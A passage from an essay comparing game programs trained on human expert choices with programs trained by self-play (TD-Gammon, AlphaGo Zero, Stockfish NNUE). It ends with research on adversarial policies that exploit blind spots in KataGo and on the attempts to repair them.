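| What the program learned from | Raw board only | Raw board and handmade features |
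|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Its own games | 66.2% | 73% |

The self-play network with the raw board as input played Neurogammon evenly over a direct match of 10,000 games. A self-play network with Neurogammon's features added to its input won nearly 60 percent of its games against Neurogammon and was the basis of the first version of TD-Gammon.

The column for the raw board contains the closest comparison. Both networks had the same design and the same description of the board, and the self-play network won their direct match by 55 percent to 45 over 10,000 games. In the tests against Gammontool, that program played both sides once the checkers had passed each other and only a race remained. This concealed the self-play network's poor racing, but the weakness mattered little. When Tesauro later tested the same network against another opponent, letting it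 play its own races lowered its score by about one percentage point.

The expert-trained network learned from just over 15,000 positions, while 200,000 games of self-play, at fifty or more moves each, contain over ten million. Adding hidden units, which let a network represent more complicated patterns, kept improving the self-play networks but had made no difference in the earlier experiments with expert choices. Tesauro could not explain this at the time, but a shortage of examples is a plausible reason, since a larger network needs more of them before its extra capacity is useful. If so, part of the seven-point gap exists because experts have time to label relatively few positions, and the gap would shrink if they could label millions.

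The result also fits poorly with the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. The comparison-trained network that preceded Neurogammon won only 42 percent of 400 games against Tesauro, whose choices it had learned from. It agreed with his choice in about 65 percent of ordinary positions. Since it still played worse than its teacher, its errors in copying him probably limited it more than his mistaken beliefs about backgammon did.

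Tesauro noticed that copying an expert's move can hurt a learner that cannot follow it up, even when the move is best for the expert. The expert-trained networks imitated his positional style, which relied on blocking the opponent. That style often led to long blockades and back games, which are hard to play, and the networks handled them badly. The self-play networks preferred running and tactical fights. They may have missed some of his better plans, but they had learned to handle the positions that their own plans produced.

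For premise 2, this mechanism is different from a ceiling or a lack of exploration. It can operate even when the expert is right about everything. It matters most while the learner is weaker than the expert, but the argument from games concerns learners that have become stronger.

### Expert knowledge as input and as target

Human knowledge helped in both rows of the table. The handmade features came with a gain of nearly six percentage points for the expert-trained programs and nearly seven for the self-play programs. The features may not account for all of the improvement, because the best self-play network that used them was also larger, with 80 hidden units instead of 40, and it trained for more than 300,000 games. But the experiments with marked positions also suggest that the features helped. When Tesauro and Sejnowski removed them from the input of the network trained on those positions,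 its win rate against Gammontool fell from 59 percent to 41.

The features and the expert choices both came from human understanding of backgammon, but training uses the features as inputs and the expert choices as targets. A feature might encode how likely the opponent is to hit a blot. The results of the games then determine how much weight it gets, and if it is useless, training can reduce its influence to almost nothing. Training on expert choices pushes the network's output towards the expert's move, even when the network preferred a better one.

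Experts overvalued the 21-point relative to the 17-point, the two anchors from Joe Sylvester's 4-4. A programmer could give a self-play network one input for each anchor, and the network could still learn that the 17-point was nearly as good. Training the network on thousands of expert choices that favoured the 21-point would teach it the experts' mistake along with everything they got right.

A network can also make mistakes because its inputs hide a difference it needs. In an early version of the network that learned from marks, a single input unit switched on both when a move made a new point and when it changed the number of checkers on a point the player already held. Making the 5-point is so valuable that training gave this unit a large positive weight there. The network then piled extra checkers onto the 5-point after it had already made it, a wasteful habit that no expert had recommended.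 Tesauro and Sejnowski fixed this by giving the two events separate units.

The features did not limit TD-Gammon to the skill of the people who devised them. Version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against world-class opponents. Version 2.1, which had more training and looked slightly further ahead, lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that the program surpassed the best human players with shallow lookahead, and that at least two neural networks by other programmers also appeared capable of superhuman play.

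Approval rewards are more like the training targets Tesauro set by scoring moves from −100 to +100 than like his handmade features, because they specify what the learner's output should be. TD-Gammon's success with handmade features is therefore not evidence that approval rewards are harmless. It does show that a system can use human knowledge without being trained on human targets.

### How much was due to backgammon itself

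Self-play had disappointed researchers for decades before TD-Gammon. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that TD-Gammon succeeded mainly because of the nature of backgammon. To test this, they replaced TD learning with a very crude method. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero and added random noise to those weights to make a challenger. The two networks played pairs of games with the same dice rolls but the sides reversed, so that luck would largely cancel out. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's.

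After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won 45 percent. They thought this was about as good as Tesauro's networks of 1992, and concluded that TD learning had helped but not been essential.

They credited the dice and the reversals of fortune in backgammon. Using rollouts of positions from their champion's games, they found that a player's chance of winning usually stays between 15 and 85 percent while the two sides' checkers are still in contact. Nearly every move can therefore affect the result and give a learner useful information. If an early mistake decided the game, a beginner would learn very little from the later moves. They also found that the network improved faster against itself than against a fixed opponent. It soon had little left to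 learn from a weak opponent, and it lost too often to a strong one at the start.

Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) by testing his old networks against Pubeval. They won 50.7 percent of games with 10 hidden units, 55.7 percent with 20 and 60.2 percent with 40. The network with 20 is the fair comparison, because Pollack and Blair used almost the same design. He converted its lead into 400 to 550 points on the rating scale of human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, the network won at most 41 percent of games. Its weights stayed so small that it in effect added a separate bonus for each feature of the board and didn't learn how the value of one feature depends on the others.

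Pollack and Blair were therefore wrong about the size of the gap, and the learning method mattered a great deal. Their explanation of why self-play works at all is better supported. Random changes and a few games per round produced a network that played nearly as well as Pubeval, a program with an expert's preferences built in. That approach seems unlikely to work in most games. Tesauro had listed several ways dice help: they lead the learner into varied positions, ensure that even random play eventually ends, and make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions.

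Learning from results is unusually easy in backgammon, so self-play was an unusually strong alternative to an expert's advice. This limits how far the comparison extends beyond backgammon, but the expert-trained network still lost to self-play in the same game with the same design.

### AlphaGo Zero's training

Go has no dice, and a mistake in the opening can lose the game two hundred moves later. Tesauro predicted in 1995 that self-play in such games would need some artificial source of variety. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero adds it. The program chooses its first 30 moves in each training game partly at random, and noise in its search ensures that it may try any legal move.

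The program has the same kind of network as AlphaZero, and its training consists of three processes that run side by side. One plays games with the best network so far, simulating 1,600 lines before every move. Another adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. The third plays each updated network against the current best for 400 games, and the newcomer takes over if it wins more than 55 percent. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, has three terms:

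loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result (+1 or −1 for the player to move) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each legal move a, the middle term compares p(a), the probability the network gives the move, with π(a), the probability the search gives it after 1,600 simulations. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions.

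Suppose there are only two sensible moves. The network gives them probabilities of 40 and 60 percent, but the search, after looking ahead, gives them 70 and 30. The middle term is then 0.79. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network also gives them 70 and 30. Reducing this term therefore trains the network to predict the search's result without searching, and the next search starts from better predictions. The search plays much better than the network alone. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

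The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games, and then beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis say the new method is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match is weak evidence for this, because the two programs differed in much more than their use of human data. AlphaGo Lee had an older kind of network and used separate networks to choose moves and predict results. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games, the newer kind of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Lee had also learned partly from self-play, which was used to train its network for predicting results.

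### The twin that learned from human games

The same researchers ran a much better controlled test. They trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, on human games from KGS, an online Go server. The loss had the same form, but the middle term used the human player's move instead of the search probabilities, assigning 100 percent to that move and zero to every other. If the second network gave the human's move a probability of 40 percent, the middle term was 0.92, and at 90 percent it was 0.11. Any probability the network put on a different move therefore increased the loss, even if that move was better.

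At first, the network trained on expert games played better than AlphaGo Zero, which had started from random moves. But AlphaGo Zero overtook and defeated it within the first 24 hours of self-play training. After three days of training, the network trained on expert games predicted human moves better than any earlier program. The researchers also tested both networks, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days, on records of professional games.

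| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting professional results |
|---|---|---|
| Twin trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual results, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a network that always predicted an even game would score 0.25. According to the preprint's main text, the twin predicted results better, but these figures come from the paper's own data tables and favour AlphaGo Zero.

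Of the two Go networks, the one that better predicted professionals' moves was therefore the weaker player. A developer who used agreement with experts to choose between them would have kept the wrong one. In backgammon, too, the expert-trained networks had agreed more often with an expert's choices on positions with contact but won fewer games.

AlphaGo Zero's lead over its twin in predicting the results of professional games is more surprising, because it had never trained on human games. Some of this lead may be due to how the twin was trained. The researchers gave the squared error only a hundredth of its usual weight to stop the twin from memorising results. The twin also had to apply what it learned from KGS players to professionals. On KGS games that it had not trained on, its error was 0.185, close to AlphaGo Zero's error on professional games.

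A program can become stronger without playing less like a human. AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's move about half the time, in positions that may have hundreds of legal moves. Of its two versions, the one with the larger network was much stronger and agreed with professionals slightly more often.

The comparison has a serious weakness as a test of premise 2, because the KGS games that the twin learned to imitate were played by amateurs well below professional level. AlphaGo Zero imitated a search that was soon stronger than any human. The twin's defeat shows, as expected, that a program learns to play better from a good teacher than from a mediocre one. It does not show how a twin would have done with millions of games by the best professionals. No such collection exists, because professionals have not played that many games.

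The human games also gave the twin less information about each position. A game record contains only the move played, so the twin never learned whether the player had considered another move nearly as good, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gives a probability to every move it has considered. AlphaGo Zero kept producing new games as it improved, including games in which it made its latest mistakes and lost. The twin trained on a fixed collection of human games, so it never saw the consequences of its own errors. Similarly, the backgammon networks that copied Tesauro's moves reached positions they could not play.

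### AlphaGo Master and a human start

Neither the twin nor the expert-trained backgammon networks later learned from their own games. Premise 2 is harder to defend for a program that does, because self-play could correct whatever the human teacher got wrong. The best test of this is AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online. It used the same network architecture, self-play algorithm and kind of search as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games, kept AlphaGo Lee's handmade input features, and still played fast games to the end during its search to help evaluate positions.

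Master was rated 4,858, and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. With a gap of 327 points, the stronger side should score about 87 percent, and AlphaGo Zero won their match 89 games to 11. Each program ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, so AlphaGo Zero didn't win by using more hardware during play.

The difference of 327 points has at least three possible sources. Master's human start may have left it with habits that self-play never removed, its handmade features may have emphasized the wrong things, or the fast games may have added errors to its evaluations. AlphaGo Zero differed from Master in all three respects, so the match cannot separate their effects. The amount of training may also have mattered. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games, but Silver and colleagues give no comparable figures for Master. If the features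 caused the difference, the kind of human knowledge that had helped TD-Gammon would have hurt Master.

Training two copies of AlphaGo Zero for the same length of time, one from random weights and one from the weights of the twin trained on human games, could settle the matter. Neither copy would use handmade features. If the copy with the human start stopped improving at a lower level, that would be good evidence that habits learned from human games can persist through self-play. If it reached the same level, the human start would have done no harm and probably saved some time. The match between Master and AlphaGo Zero is compatible with both possibilities.

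Starting from human games did not limit Master to human-level play. It was over 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had already beaten one of the best players in the world. Developers still train programs on human games first. *Mastering Chinese Chess AI(Xiangqi) Without Search* (2024) describes a program that learns Chinese chess this way and then becomes much stronger through reinforcement learning. Its training also improved greatly when the network received both sides' possible moves as an extra input, which comes from the rules rather than expert opinion.

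Master is an imperfect model of an approval reward because it was trained to match human moves only at the beginning. After that, training could favour a move that professionals disliked whenever it won games. If a developer uses an approval reward until training ends, results alone never determine what the model learns, and an error in the graders' judgement continues to affect the model for as long as they grade.

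## Handwritten and learned evaluation in chess engines

The backgammon and Go programs learned either from people's moves or from their own games. In chess, programmers wrote human judgement directly into the evaluation functions of the strongest engines. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, relied on a handwritten evaluation until August 2020, when its developers replaced it with a small neural network. They could run both evaluations in the same engine, which gives a closer comparison of human-written and learned judgement than a match between two different programs.

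### How the handwritten evaluation worked

The Stockfish team describes the old evaluation as a function, based on chess concepts, that experts wrote by hand and then tuned with test games. It covered features such as mobility and king safety, as well as the transition from middlegame to endgame, which the developers were still refining in Stockfish 11, released in early 2020. The transition matters because a feature can be important at one stage and trivial at another. For example, a king without pawn cover is in danger while the queens are on the board but often safe once most pieces are gone.

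In an invented example, White has an extra pawn and both bishops, but an exposed king. The evaluation gives each of these features a middlegame weight and an endgame weight, measured in pawns.

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pawn | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Both bishops | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Exposed king | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.4 | +1.6 |

Most of the pieces are still on the board, so the program treats the position as three-quarters middlegame and one-quarter endgame. The score is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = +0.7, or a little less than a pawn in White's favour.

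Suppose a volunteer suspects that the middlegame penalty for the exposed king should be 1.1 instead of 0.9, which would lower the score to +0.55. Fishtest, the project's testing system, plays the changed version against the current one on volunteers' computers, and the developers adopt the change if the results are good enough. Detecting a gain of two or three Elo points takes tens of thousands of games. In 2019, Fishtest sometimes played 25,600 games a minute.

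People chose the concepts in the handwritten evaluation, but game results helped set their weights. If masters had overrated the danger to an exposed king, Fishtest could have corrected the weight, but it could not supply a concept that nobody had proposed. A list of terms is also a clumsy way to express how the importance of each one depends on where all the other pieces stand. A network that beats this evaluation therefore shows the limits of what people managed to write down, but not necessarily that their beliefs about chess were false.

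### AlphaZero's matches and Stockfish's recovery

AlphaZero learned chess with much the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish 8, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 57 percent, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had ten times as much time, and it did about as well against a newer development version of Stockfish.

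Stockfish 11 still had a handwritten evaluation, and its developers put it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Stockfish 11 and AlphaZero never met, but subtracting AlphaZero's 52-point lead over the older version suggests that Stockfish 11 would have won comfortably. This estimate assumes that a gain measured against one set of opponents carries over to another. A new version of Stockfish may be especially good at exploiting weaknesses in older versions that AlphaZero may not have. Hardware also complicates the comparison, because engines like AlphaZero need graphics processors while Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, so testers can establish only a rough equivalence between the two (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021, *Chess AI*).

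Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that set out to reproduce DeepMind's unreleased AlphaZero, provides better evidence. Volunteers' computers generate its training games by self-play. Leela won a season of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019, and Stockfish won the next season that October by beating an engine derived from Leela. At that time, an engine with a handwritten evaluation could still compete with the best engines trained by self-play.

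None of these results isolates the effect of the evaluation function. Stockfish's was crude but fast, and an engine with the worse evaluation can still win if its search is strong enough to compensate.

### Replacing the evaluation inside one engine

The network that replaced it is called NNUE, an abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network" written backwards. Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and a programmer known as nodchip added it to Stockfish the following year. According to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, each input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as whether the white king is on g1 and a black knight on f4. Each king has 41,024 of these inputs, and the first layer has about 10.5 million weights. None of the inputs represents a concept such as king safety, but because they include the king's square, the network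 can learn that the knight is more dangerous when the king is on g1 than when it is on the far side of the board.

A network of this size would normally be too slow for Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions a second. But most moves change only two or three inputs, so the program stores the first layer's sums and adjusts them after each move instead of recalculating them. The remaining layers are tiny. Even so, Stockfish searched only about half as many positions per second with the network as without it.

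In August 2020 the developers played the two evaluations against each other inside the same engine. In 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 92.8 Elo points with a margin of error of about two. Another 40,000 games, with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, gave a lead of 89.5. Both results already account for the network slowing the search. If the conditions favoured either evaluation, it was probably the old one, because the developers had spent years tuning the search to work with it.

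The gap later grew. Stefan Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, switched Stockfish 16's handwritten evaluation back on and had the engine play 14,000 games against 14 other engines. This version was rated 3484, 295 points below the normal version's 3779. Jörg Oster, a programmer who had contributed to the switch, objected that the gap also reflects search improvements designed around the network, which may not help the old evaluation.

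Another entry on Pohl's list supports Oster. The last version of Stockfish from the handwritten era is rated 3470, only 14 points below Stockfish 16 with the old evaluation. Three years of work on the search therefore added almost nothing to an engine with the old evaluation, though it presumably helped the version with the network. Some of the 295 points come from the combination of network and search. However, the newer search does not seem to have handicapped the old evaluation, which scored no worse with it than with the search built for it. The 2020 test remains the better measure of the effect of the swap alone.

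Stockfish's developers at first kept the handwritten evaluation alongside the network. Within weeks of adopting the network, they found that using the old evaluation in lopsided positions gained about 20 Elo points, because it was faster and accuracy mattered less there. By July 2023 most of that benefit had gone. Removing the old evaluation lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each, according to the developers' note, which *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* reprints. The removal let them delete about a quarter of Stockfish's code. They still thought the old evaluation "probably the best of its class", but it had not suggested new inputs for the network, as they had hoped it would. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it, and used a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge.

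### Where the training labels came from

A network learns to evaluate positions from examples, each labeled with the score it should predict. NNUE's first labels were based on the handwritten evaluation, so its success is not another example of learning only from game results.

Henk Drost, who posts as Raphexon, published nodchip's training instructions in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* in May 2020. In the first round, the original Stockfish generates positions and scores each one by searching eight moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It uses the handwritten evaluation to score the positions where the search stops. A network with random weights then learns to predict the search's scores from the position alone. In later rounds, the newest network replaces the handwritten evaluation in producing the next set of scores. nodchip's *Stockfish NNUE*, a later version of the guide,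 recommends searching deeper each round.

The instructions also allow the outcome of the game to influence the label, through a setting called λ (unrelated to the λ in TD-Gammon's training rule). With scores and results both on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the network in effect learns to predict

target = λ × searched score + (1 − λ) × game result

Nodchip's instructions from May set λ to 0.5, so if the search gives White a score of 0.70 and White loses, the target is 0.35. The July guide preserved in sf-x's *Stockfish NNUE* sets λ to 1, which makes the target 0.70. The game's result then has no effect, and a first-round network learns only from searches that use the human-designed evaluation.

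A volunteer called sergiovieri trained the network that Stockfish adopted in August 2020, but exactly how is uncertain. Networks that summer commonly went through several rounds of training, so its labels probably derived from the handwritten evaluation through earlier networks. One round may not have been enough to surpass the handwritten evaluation. Drost guessed that nodchip's first released network, which had simpler inputs and a single round of training, would score a little over 3100 on an engine rating list, well below Stockfish at the time.

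Stockfish's training labels soon changed. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on Leela's data. Stockfish 14 used billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. In *NNUE training set generation*, the engine programmer Connor McMonigle wrote in reply to Apostol that Leela had supplied the labels for most of these positions. Pohl's 295-point gap is therefore between the handwritten evaluation and a network that had learned largely from a self-play engine. The 93-point gap in 2020 is more interesting for premise 2, because that network's training had probably begun with human-designed scores.

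### How search improves on a human-designed teacher

A programmer posting as lir (2026), in *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation*, argued that a network trained on a set of scores "cannot become better than the dataset allows". Another user replied that if the scores come from a search, the network could well be better than the evaluation used in that search.

Suppose White is a pawn up and the handwritten evaluation gives the position +1.0. A search of eight half-moves finds that Black can trap White's bishop, and every way of avoiding this is worse for White. The positions at the end of the search score about −2, so the original position's training label is −2. Both numbers come from the handwritten evaluation, but the second reflects the next eight half-moves. After training on millions of such examples, the network can recognise, without searching, that a bishop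 is about to be trapped. When Stockfish uses the network at the end of its own search, the effect is similar to searching several half-moves further, which is why Maharaj and colleagues call the network a "search depth multiplier".

The endgame databases described earlier can be used to measure how much search improves on a poor evaluation. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested an early Leela network, which had received only 60 updates since its random start, on all 1.58 million relevant positions with a queen against a rook. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, the network made 141,104 mistakes. With a search of 400 simulations, it made 3,750, slightly fewer than the 4,011 that a much stronger network made without search. A learner trained to copy the moves the weak network chose with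 search would have had far better examples than one trained to copy the moves it chose without search.

Search does not correct every error in the evaluation. If the handwritten evaluation overvalues a pair of bishops by 0.3, and the bishops are still on the board eight half-moves later, the label will also be about 0.3 too high. Search helps when a mistake leads, within the search depth, to a consequence that the evaluation scores correctly, such as the loss of a piece. An error about a slow positional advantage can pass unchanged from teacher to student. Later rounds may expose it by looking further ahead, and a λ below 1 lets game results help correct it.

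A network may also improve on its teacher because it can represent relations between pieces that no one wrote down. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, trained a small network for Chinese chess on scores derived from a simple handwritten evaluation that gave each piece a value based on its square. The network won 65 percent of games against that evaluation, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and no longer fell for an opening trap in which the opponent gives up four pawns for an attack. Tan and Watkinson Medina do not report the number of games or make clear whether the training scores came from search, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of search from the effect of the network's design.

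The chess evidence does not support premise 2 in its general form, because a network whose training probably began with a human-designed evaluation later beat that evaluation by a wide margin. The premise is more plausible when the judge scores a move by how it looks. A flawed judge can still train a stronger player if it scores what the move leads to several steps later. A chess program can look ahead reliably because the rules specify every legal reply.

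### Errors that remain

The databases also show how modern engines go wrong, though these tests cover learned evaluations, not the old handwritten one. In endings with a queen against a rook, Haque and colleagues' stronger Leela network made 4,011 mistakes without search and 46 with 400 simulations. Without search, it went wrong in 2 percent of the drawn positions but only 0.15 percent of the won ones. Draws make up 3.4 percent of this ending, and the network generally made more errors on kinds of decision that are rare in the database. A short search occasionally made the choice of move worse. In one position the network ranked a winning pawn move first, but after 1,600 simulations it chose a king move that only draws, because it overrated the resulting position. It returned to the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations.

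*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares Leela with Stockfish 15.1. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, while Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 percent. In the four endings where the researchers added a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them shrank. The figures understate Stockfish's strength, because the researchers used a setting that limits it to 2850 Elo. Stockfish was better in several endings, including queen and rook against a lone pawn. Most of its few mistakes in that ending came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, a capture people rarely miss.

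An endgame study, a type of composed puzzle, exposed a different kind of error. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material and wins by giving up more. When Maharaj and colleagues tried a corrected version, Stockfish 14 found the forced checkmate after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Stockfish was slow because it devotes less search to moves that look unpromising, such as sacrifices by the side that is already behind. Leela had not found the checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Its network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4 percent, less than half that of a tempting alternative, and 92.5 percent of its search went to the alternative.

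Once the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, about a hundredth of the number Stockfish needed from the same point. Leela's evaluation made its search efficient along the right line, but had kept it from exploring that line on its own. Leela learned this evaluation through self-play, so human preferences are not the only thing that can keep a program from exploring unfamiliar moves.

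### Practice in 2026

By 2026 Stockfish's developers had moved entirely to learned evaluation but still used human ideas about chess. Stockfish 18 gave the network extra inputs for which pieces are under threat, and its developers trained networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. Stockfish 19 removed some redundant threat inputs, added inputs describing pairs of pawns, and dropped the second, small network because the engine played better without it. Its training data grew to hundreds of billions of positions, and a strong Leela network scored all of them.

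Each of these releases was up to about 45 Elo points stronger than the one before, though the new inputs were only one of many changes. Like the handmade features in TD-Gammon, these inputs are human ideas but are not used as training targets.

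## Hidden weaknesses of self-play and games that depend on human conventions

The comparisons so far mostly measured average strength, but a program can win nearly every ordinary game and still misjudge a kind of position that its training games almost never contained. Self-play carries this risk because the program learns only about positions its own play produces. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Trudeau and Bowling, who found that starting every training game from the opening position can weaken what a program learns about important positions deeper in the game. An opponent with different habits may steer the game into one of those positions.

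### AlphaGo's collapse after move 78

AlphaGo had won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and seemed to be winning the fourth when Lee played a wedge in the centre at move 78. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and that the figure dropped sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

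Lee's move probably should not have worked. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that Redmond, the professional who had commentated on the match, became convinced on reviewing the game that AlphaGo had a good answer. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review using the engine KataGo, supports this view, finding that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. On this evidence, Lee won by reaching a position that AlphaGo misjudged, not by finding a flaw in its earlier play.

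On the Lex Fridman Podcast, DeepMind's David Silver recalled that in about one game in five, AlphaGo had what the team called a delusion, a gap in its knowledge that lasted for tens of moves. For that reason, he had predicted that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol 4–1. He attributed the delusions partly to the human games AlphaGo had learned from and partly to its search and learning algorithm, and he thought more self-play would remove them. In two-player games, he said, self-play is certain to reach perfect play if the program can store a separate value for every position.

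Go has around 10^170 positions, so no program can visit them all. A neural network has to generalise from the positions it has trained on, and it can correct only the errors that its games expose. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is a cleaner test of Silver's remedy than move 78, because it learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, while AlphaGo had learned from both human games and self-play.

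### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the program would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers first matched it against early versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and deeper searches as its win rate rose.

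The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker. This attacker forms a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. If KataGo doesn't respond in time, the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

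| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the extra passing rule in the first two tests but not in the last two. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. Deeper search is not a practical defence, because ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 simulations per move, and training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

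Even so, the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Elo cannot represent this, because it gives each player a single number. If KataGo is rated above the amateurs and the attacker is rated above KataGo, the attacker should easily beat the amateurs. A high rating therefore doesn't rule out a simple way to beat the program.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the plan by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. In ordinary play against such bots, the human gets the extra stones. Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a July 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone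 advantage. Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack, told Scientific American that he had struggled with whether to keep calling such programs superhuman.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of its games against the new network at 4,096 simulations per move.

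*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this repair on later versions of KataGo, which had also trained on variations of the ring that online players had found. A new ring attack beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 simulations, but in only 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. Another attack exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training, but a further ring attack then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations.

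The second repair was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played the latest attacker in 18 percent of its training games. It learned to beat every attacker it had met, but the last attacker, which had trained against the final version, still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the arms race. It won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the repair gave some protection.

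For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's lead developer had suggested that this might prevent it from judging large groups correctly. A ring attack beat the new program in 78 percent of games at 65,536 simulations.

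Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that plays exactly like the learner gives it little reason to explore. The arms race suggests self-play is not the whole explanation. Nearly a fifth of those training games were against an attacker, and the network still failed when the next attacker built a slightly different ring. People hardly notice the difference and defend equally well against both. How neural networks generalise may therefore be part of the problem, and a network trained on human judgements would share it.

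### Whether human feedback would have caught the flaw

Experts who graded KataGo's ordinary self-play games would probably have missed the weakness, because those games seldom produced the positions that reveal it. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. To find it, they needed a program trained to win by any legal means. If experts had scored that program's moves for good style, they would have marked down the plan that exposed the weakness.

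Once the ring was on the board, an expert could have marked down KataGo's careless moves long before the capture, since even amateurs can see that the stones are in danger. But the loss also counts against those moves. Training on the results of such games was enough for KataGo to defeat each attacker it had already faced. The win-or-loss reward was therefore correct in these positions, but they came up too rarely in training.

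Human judgement was more useful for choosing what to practise. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told Lantz that KataGo's community collects positions the engine misreads so that the engine can train on them. People suggest positions the engine may misplay, and it learns how to play them from the results of games started there. This is a reason to keep people involved in training, but it does not require rewarding moves that people approve of.

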